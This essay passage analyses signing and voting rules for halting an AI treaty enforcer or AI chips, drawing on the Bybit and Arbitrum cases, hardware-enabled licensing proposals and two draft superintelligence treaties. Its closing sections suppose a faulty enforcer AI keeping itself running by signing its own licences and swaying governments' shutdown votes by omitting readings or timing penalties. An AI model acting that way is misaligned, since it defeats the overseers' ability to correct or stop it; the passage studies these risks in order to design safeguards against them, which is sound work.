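Giving keys to separate people did not protect the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. Its reserve wallet required three signatures, and three authorized people signed. Their screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the order they signed gave thieves control of the reserve wallet. Requiring more signatures might not have helped, because the additional signers would have seen the same false display.

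This is the same common-cause failure that reactor engineers face, except that an attacker will look for the shared part. If ten governments use the same program to read a shutdown order, Northland needs to tamper with only that program.

Arbitrum's procedure has a similar dependency. In April its contributors prepared the transaction, and council members verified it before signing. How the members verify a transaction matters more than whether nine or ten of them do it. Each of the fifteen governments should decode the order with software it has written or commissioned, then compare its result with the others' over a separate channel. A short order such as "Stop the enforcer" is easier to check than a new version of the enforcer's program, so the treaty might fix the text of the few orders it allows and require a slower process for software updates.

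### How far states resemble token holders

A thief usually wants a blockchain to keep running, because a halt traps the money. This is part of the reason small groups can hold the power to pause systems on Ethereum. The same reason doesn't apply under the treaty, because Northland wants the enforcer to stop. The Arbitrum freezes were more like a chip lock than a shutdown, since they stopped one suspect and left everyone else alone.

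Thieves drained Binance's wallets in about twenty minutes, so even a four-hour response could save only the funds they had not yet moved. Northland's training run takes weeks, which leaves time for a vote on whether to keep it locked. Westland's hospitals have less time. Binance promised to cover its losses from its own funds, but money may not repair the harm to the hospitals.

The greatest difference is that the key holders on a blockchain answer to courts. After the April freeze, people with earlier judgments against North Korea claimed the Ether, and a court order of 1 May restricted its transfer. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96% of votes in a preliminary poll still favoured releasing it to help the victims. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that Margaret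 Garnett, a federal judge in Manhattan, then changed the order so that token holders could hold a binding vote and transfer the Ether, with the legal restraint still applying to it once the recipient had it.

Binance's proposal to recover the October funds promises to cover council members' legal costs and liabilities without a cap, so individual members evidently face some risk from lawsuits. The fifteen states could use that risk by giving keys to named judges or engineers whom a tribunal can question, but the government of the country where each one lives could order them to sign or forbid it. If Southland's government holds the key itself, no court in Manhattan can make it explain why it refuses to release Westland's chips.

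## Proposals for AI chips and AI treaties: who must sign for the system to run

Blockchain councils sign an order to stop something, but researchers who design controls for AI chips mostly propose chips that run only while somebody keeps signing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this approach offline licensing and warn that its locks may have to withstand attacks by governments. None of the published designs includes an AI enforcer, but their signing rules carry over to the fifteen states.

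### Rules that everyone signs and that expire

Aarne and Petrie (2025) present the most complete scheme in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Such a guarantee is a small tamper-resistant processor fitted to an AI chip. It holds rules, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and can block any computation that breaks them. AI changes quickly, so the processor must accept new rules, and somebody has to decide whose signatures make them valid.

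In the basic version, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every change. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, which a clock on the device counts down. If a chip has not received a new update by then, it locks. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.

The expiry date forces every chip onto the latest rules. Without it, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter update and then leave its own chips unchanged. Early versions might expire after only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

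The majority extension is meant to stop any single approver from holding the system hostage. If every renewal needed every approver's signature, one refusal would eventually lock all the chips, and the approver that refused could demand almost anything in return for signing. The threat would be worst from a state that had secretly found a way around the locks, since its own chips would keep working while everyone else's stopped.

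Letting a single approver sign extensions would create a different problem. Suppose the fifteen states agree to lower their cap. Northland signs the new rules, then secretly signs an extension of the old ones and installs it in some of its own data centres. Those chips cannot detect that a newer update exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which version they run, but Northland could say that any chips not reporting went missing in transit. The two also suggest signing devices that number each signature, so that no approver can sign two conflicting documents, though they leave the details to further research. The simplest remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. In a small group this would only partly help, because two of three approvers could still lock the system or threaten to.

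If all fifteen states were approvers, eight signatures would extend the rules. To force a halt, Northland's group of four would need four more states to withhold their signatures. To extend the rules, the five states that refuse to help Westland would need three more to sign. If everyone takes part, the chance of a wrongful halt is 0.16% and the chance of a failed one is 7%, the same as for the eight-vote rule in the reactor section. Here, though, absences count towards a halt, so with two honest governments absent, the chance of a wrongful halt rises to about 7% and the chance of a failed one falls to about 4%.

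Expiry also makes the states decide repeatedly. Under the table's assumptions, all fifteen take part, and each honest government makes a new judgment each time, with a 5% chance of mistaking a sound system for a faulty one.

| Rules last for | Renewals a year | Chance of a wrongful lapse within a year | Longest wait to stop a faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 0.6% | Three months |
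| One month | 12 | 1.8% | One month |
| One week | 52 | 8% | One week |

Westland's hospitals cannot wait three months, and weekly renewal gives Northland thirteen times as many chances as quarterly renewal. Combining a long expiry with a separate short pause, like those in the blockchain examples, would probably serve both better than any single interval.

### Why major states would want vetoes

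Aarne and Petrie also consider k-of-n voting, with extra votes for some states and perhaps a vote for a few multinational companies. They expect major states to hold out for vetoes because, as the first section explains, the others could throttle the chips a state relies on, perhaps over a political quarrel or to force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block a decision, but it needs n − k + 1. If a decision takes ten of fifteen votes, a state with five would still lose to the other ten.

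The two authors acknowledge that vetoes have drawbacks. The approver most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone, and each additional approver slows every change. Some states might welcome a supermajority that could restrain one overly powerful member, provided each is unsure whether it would be that member. Smaller states could share an approver's seat.

A ratchet that only let rules become more permissive would also ease the fear of being singled out, because nobody could later add a restriction aimed at one country. But nobody could add a needed restriction either, or force anyone to install a repair for a flaw that let too much through.

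A veto can also block repairs, since a state that finds a way to evade the rules can refuse to sign the update that would close the gap. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows for different kinds of update to need different approvers. The fifteen states could require eight signatures for a repair and all fifteen for a new restriction. They would then face the EU's problem of deciding which category a proposal belongs to. Updates that change the approval rules need the highest threshold, because otherwise eight states could pass a "repair" that removed the other seven from the list of approvers.

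The signing rule also affects whether cheating pays. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs under an agreement that is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race would be worth W, the race would end in catastrophe for both with probability d, and the first bloc to break out would otherwise win with probability p. Losing is worth nothing. Neither bloc gains by breaking out if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With d at 10%, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74% if W is 1.5, or below 56% if W is 2. Chips that enforce rules can raise p, because a state that unlocks its own chips competes against rivals whose chips are still locked. If unlocking the rivals' chips required every approver's signature, the cheating state could block it by refusing to sign. The fifteen states would therefore need a separate rule for unlocking everyone's chips after a proven breakout, with no vote for the state that broke out.

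### A fallback for chips whose rules have expired

Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, an expired chip would revert to a stricter baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. Small clusters with slow network connections could still run any computation, and work that the approvers had once cleared, such as running a model they judged safe, could stay permitted permanently. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

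This would help Westland's hospitals more than any voting rule in the earlier examples. Their scan-reading software was approved long ago, so it could keep running through a lapse, a deadlock or a mistaken lock. Since a failed attempt to halt the system would then do less harm, the states could accept a higher threshold for halting it, which would give Northland less chance of winning a wrongful halt.

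A baseline would also make k-of-n voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could fall back on it. But it would be very hard to build into the early versions, and major states would probably not accept being excluded indefinitely from advanced AI research.

### One signature or all of them

Licences for individual devices, unlike a rule for all devices, let the signers single out an owner. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a device would stop only if all of those states refused.

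They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing. They expect blocs to use this power rarely, but it would let a state that had fallen behind press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

Suppose five of the fifteen states issue licences, and one of them is Southland, Northland's ally. If one signature is enough, Southland can keep Northland's data centres running after a proven breach, so enforcement by licence fails. If the enforcer's own servers need the same licence, Southland alone can also keep a faulty enforcer running. If all five must sign, Southland alone can no longer keep either running, but it can shut down the enforcer or Westland's data centres whenever it likes by refusing to sign.

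### Chips that stop by themselves

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop when they don't receive fresh permission. The design doesn't rely on an "off" signal because chips may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection, so the signal might never reach them.

The design puts thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, into every chip. Each one controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. The steps are:

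- When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and does nothing.
- The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever issues licences.
- The issuer signs that number, which makes a licence valid for that one request.
- The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and raises its allowance.
- Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

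The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. To free a chip from the licensing requirement, an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate blocks without damaging the parts those blocks control. Ten thousand blocks would add only about 0.5% to the size of a large AI chip.

A vote to shut the system down achieves little if the system does not stop when told. This is a reason to use a shutdown method that does not need the system's cooperation, such as letting a licence expire.

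Petrie leaves open who should issue the licences, mentioning national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. A thief with the signing key could license every chip forever, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends requiring several independent parties to sign together, having them keep backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a threshold signature let any ten of the fifteen states sign, six could stop the chips by refusing, so Northland's group would need only two more states.

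Automatic signing would undermine the default that the system stops unless governments approve it. In one estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences a day per block, or two billion licences a day. No cabinet could review that many, so each government would run a server that signs automatically. If a government was undecided or between elections, its server would keep signing until somebody switched it off, and the system would again continue without a decision. The treaty could restore the intended default by making the server's authority to sign expire every month unless a minister renews it.

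Power cuts are another difficulty because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but a licence issued before a blackout would no longer work after it. Westland's hospitals would need a working connection to the signers before their software could restart.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in January 2025 that large AI hardware should need weekly signatures from all three of a set of international bodies to keep running. A faulty system could then continue only if all three signed, but any one body could stop all the hardware by not signing. If each body independently had a 0.1% chance each week of failing to sign in time, because of a problem such as a cyberattack or a strike, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year would be about 14%. If two signatures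 were enough, it would be about 0.016%.

Northland would look for the weakest of the three bodies. If one had a governing board of nine that decided by majority, five board members could halt hardware in every country, whatever the other two bodies thought. If a signature covered every device at once, the bodies could not favour one country's chips, but they also could not spare Westland's hospitals from a shutdown. Petrie-style licences allow both because each applies to a single request.

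### Two draft treaties with opposite voting rules

Two draft treaties against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking, share much of their wording but have very different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an Executive Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general of the treaty's agency needs two thirds.

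*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) proposes a Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without these two countries, and that a smaller Council can change the rules faster. The Council can add members, but each new member would also have a veto.

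The draft models challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's default, so an inspection needs the consent of both Council members. It also leaves out the convention's recusal rule, so China or the United States could refuse an inspection of its own site. To compensate, the draft relies on each power's intelligence services and lets states act against a violator on their own. The book's draft requires a majority of its Council, so no single state could block an inspection.

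The drafts also differ on whether a training run can go ahead without a response. Both require advance notice of medium-sized runs (10²² to 10²⁴ operations). Under the book's draft, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the site, so it cannot go ahead if either is absent.

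#### A quorum that works like a veto

The book's draft requires ten of the fifteen members to attend, so six can prevent any decision by staying away, even though a majority is eight. Northland's group would need two partners. Low turnout also makes it easier to change the limits. When the Council votes on such changes, the draft counts only members present and voting, so six votes are enough if exactly ten attend and all vote.

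In both drafts, the director-general can change the training limits immediately, without a vote, if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Neither draft requires emergency changes to tighten the limits. If the fifteen states copied this rule, Northland could try to get the director-general to raise the cap for thirty days, which might be long enough for its run. Under the book's draft, recalling the director-general would take ten votes, so Northland's group and two others could block it. The states could fix this by allowing emergency changes only when they tighten the limits.

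#### Changing the treaty

Amending the book's draft is harder. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all must accept it. If the Council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. For the fifteen states, a shutdown threshold that proved too high would therefore stay in place as long as Northland objected to lowering it. Under the MIRI draft, the two Council members could change the threshold by themselves, and the other parties could only make recommendations.

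### When the agreement itself runs out

An agreement with an end date gives its members another chance to stop enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none states conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

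Renewal by unanimity has the same weakness as the EU's old sanctions on Russia, because any one state can block it. For cases where unanimity is too unlikely, Finke suggests letting a named subset of the signatories decide. States would then compete over who is in the subset. If the fifteen states named five and required all five to agree, a seat for Southland would help Northland more than several allies outside the five.

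Finke also notes that with a fixed date, everyone knows when to lobby and developers can prepare for the day the limits end. Northland could have its data ready and its chips idle when an enforcer's mandate expired. Staggered dates for different parts of the system might help, but the Council's experience with North Korea suggests that the meters and the locks should not expire separately.

Finke also warns about automatic conditions. If limits relaxed only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Similarly, a treaty that halted the enforcer after three reported faults would give Northland a reason to arrange three faults.

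The states could instead limit vetoes by subject. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting universities and funders veto military uses of AI research, but only on grounds defined in advance and with a right of appeal. In the treaty, Southland's veto would count only if it named a listed fault, and the tribunal could overturn it. This would not work if the list were as vague as the conditions for lifting sanctions on Iraq. The paper's supporting model offers little evidence either way, because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable.

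### Stopping the chips or stopping the enforcer

The table applies each signing rule to a halt in the fifteen-state example.

| Rule | Fewest who can cause a wrongful halt | Fewest who can cause a failed halt |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie, fifteen approvers | 8 refuse to extend | 8 extend |
| Aarne and Petrie, three approvers | 2 refuse to extend | 2 extend |
| Licence from any one of five states | All 5 refuse | 1 signs |
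| Licence from all five states | 1 refuses | All 5 sign |
| Petrie, if ten of fifteen must sign | 6 refuse | 10 sign |
| Buterin, three of three bodies | 1 body refuses | All 3 sign |
| Scher and colleagues, Council of two | Both vote to stop | 1 objects |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Council of fifteen | 8 vote to stop, or possibly 6 if only ten attend | 8 vote against, or 6 stay away |

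Most of these rules were written for chips, and halting all the chips has different effects from halting an enforcer that runs on some of them. If every AI chip in the fifteen states stops, Westland's hospitals and everyone else lose their software, and Northland's training run stops too. Northland would gain from such a halt only if it had already escaped the locks, or if it was behind in AI and wanted the others to wait. If only the enforcer stops, Northland's run continues with nothing to restrain it.

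A low threshold for stopping all chips therefore helps a cheating state less than a low threshold for stopping the enforcer would, but it helps a blackmailer more. Six states that could shut down every hospital and bank relying on AI could usually win concessions just by threatening to do so.

One kind of halt can also cause the other by accident. Suppose the enforcer issues every state's chip licences and punishes violators by declining to renew theirs. Switching it off would then stop every chip in the fifteen states within days, and few governments would vote to stop a faulty enforcer if their own chips would stop too. Somebody else would have to take over signing licences, perhaps with a reserve signed in advance, like the signatures ICANN prepared during the pandemic. The states would need to agree beforehand whether Northland gets a share of that reserve while its chips are under penalty.

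Separate signing keys would avoid much of this. One set of licences could cover the enforcer's own servers, and another could cover ordinary chips, which would keep working if the enforcer's licences lapsed. The enforcer must not hold the keys for either set. If it could sign licences for the servers it runs on, it could keep itself running indefinitely.

### An enforcer that influences the voters

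All of these rules assume that governments make up their own minds, but a faulty, capable enforcer might influence them. Aarne and Petrie mention extremely effective persuasion among the abilities that could shift military power without new weapons, and Scher and colleagues list new methods of psychological manipulation among the things superintelligence might produce. An enforcer could have considerable influence with much less ability than that, because it would read every meter, write the reports governments rely on when they vote, and decide which breaches to pursue. It could leave out a reading that supported Westland, or ignore a small breach by a state that had not decided how to vote.

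The 7% chance of a failed halt under an eight-vote rule assumes that each willing state recognizes a fault 90% of the time. If the enforcer's reports lowered that to 70%, the rule would fail 62% of the time. At that rate, a five-vote rule would fail only 5% of the time, but it would make it easier for states to halt a sound enforcer by mistake. Limiting the enforcer's influence on states' judgment would therefore be better than lowering the threshold to compensate for it.

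The treaty could allow the AI enforcer to report only raw readings in a fixed format and leave people to write the reports. The treaty could also bar the enforcer from imposing or lifting penalties while a shutdown vote is pending, so that it could not use them to influence the vote.

Whether the enforcer runs or stops by default matters here too. If stopping it took ten votes, it would need to confuse only one government into waiting for better information, because five already refuse to help Westland. If it needed a licence with eight signatures to run, it would have to get ministers from three more governments to sign by name.
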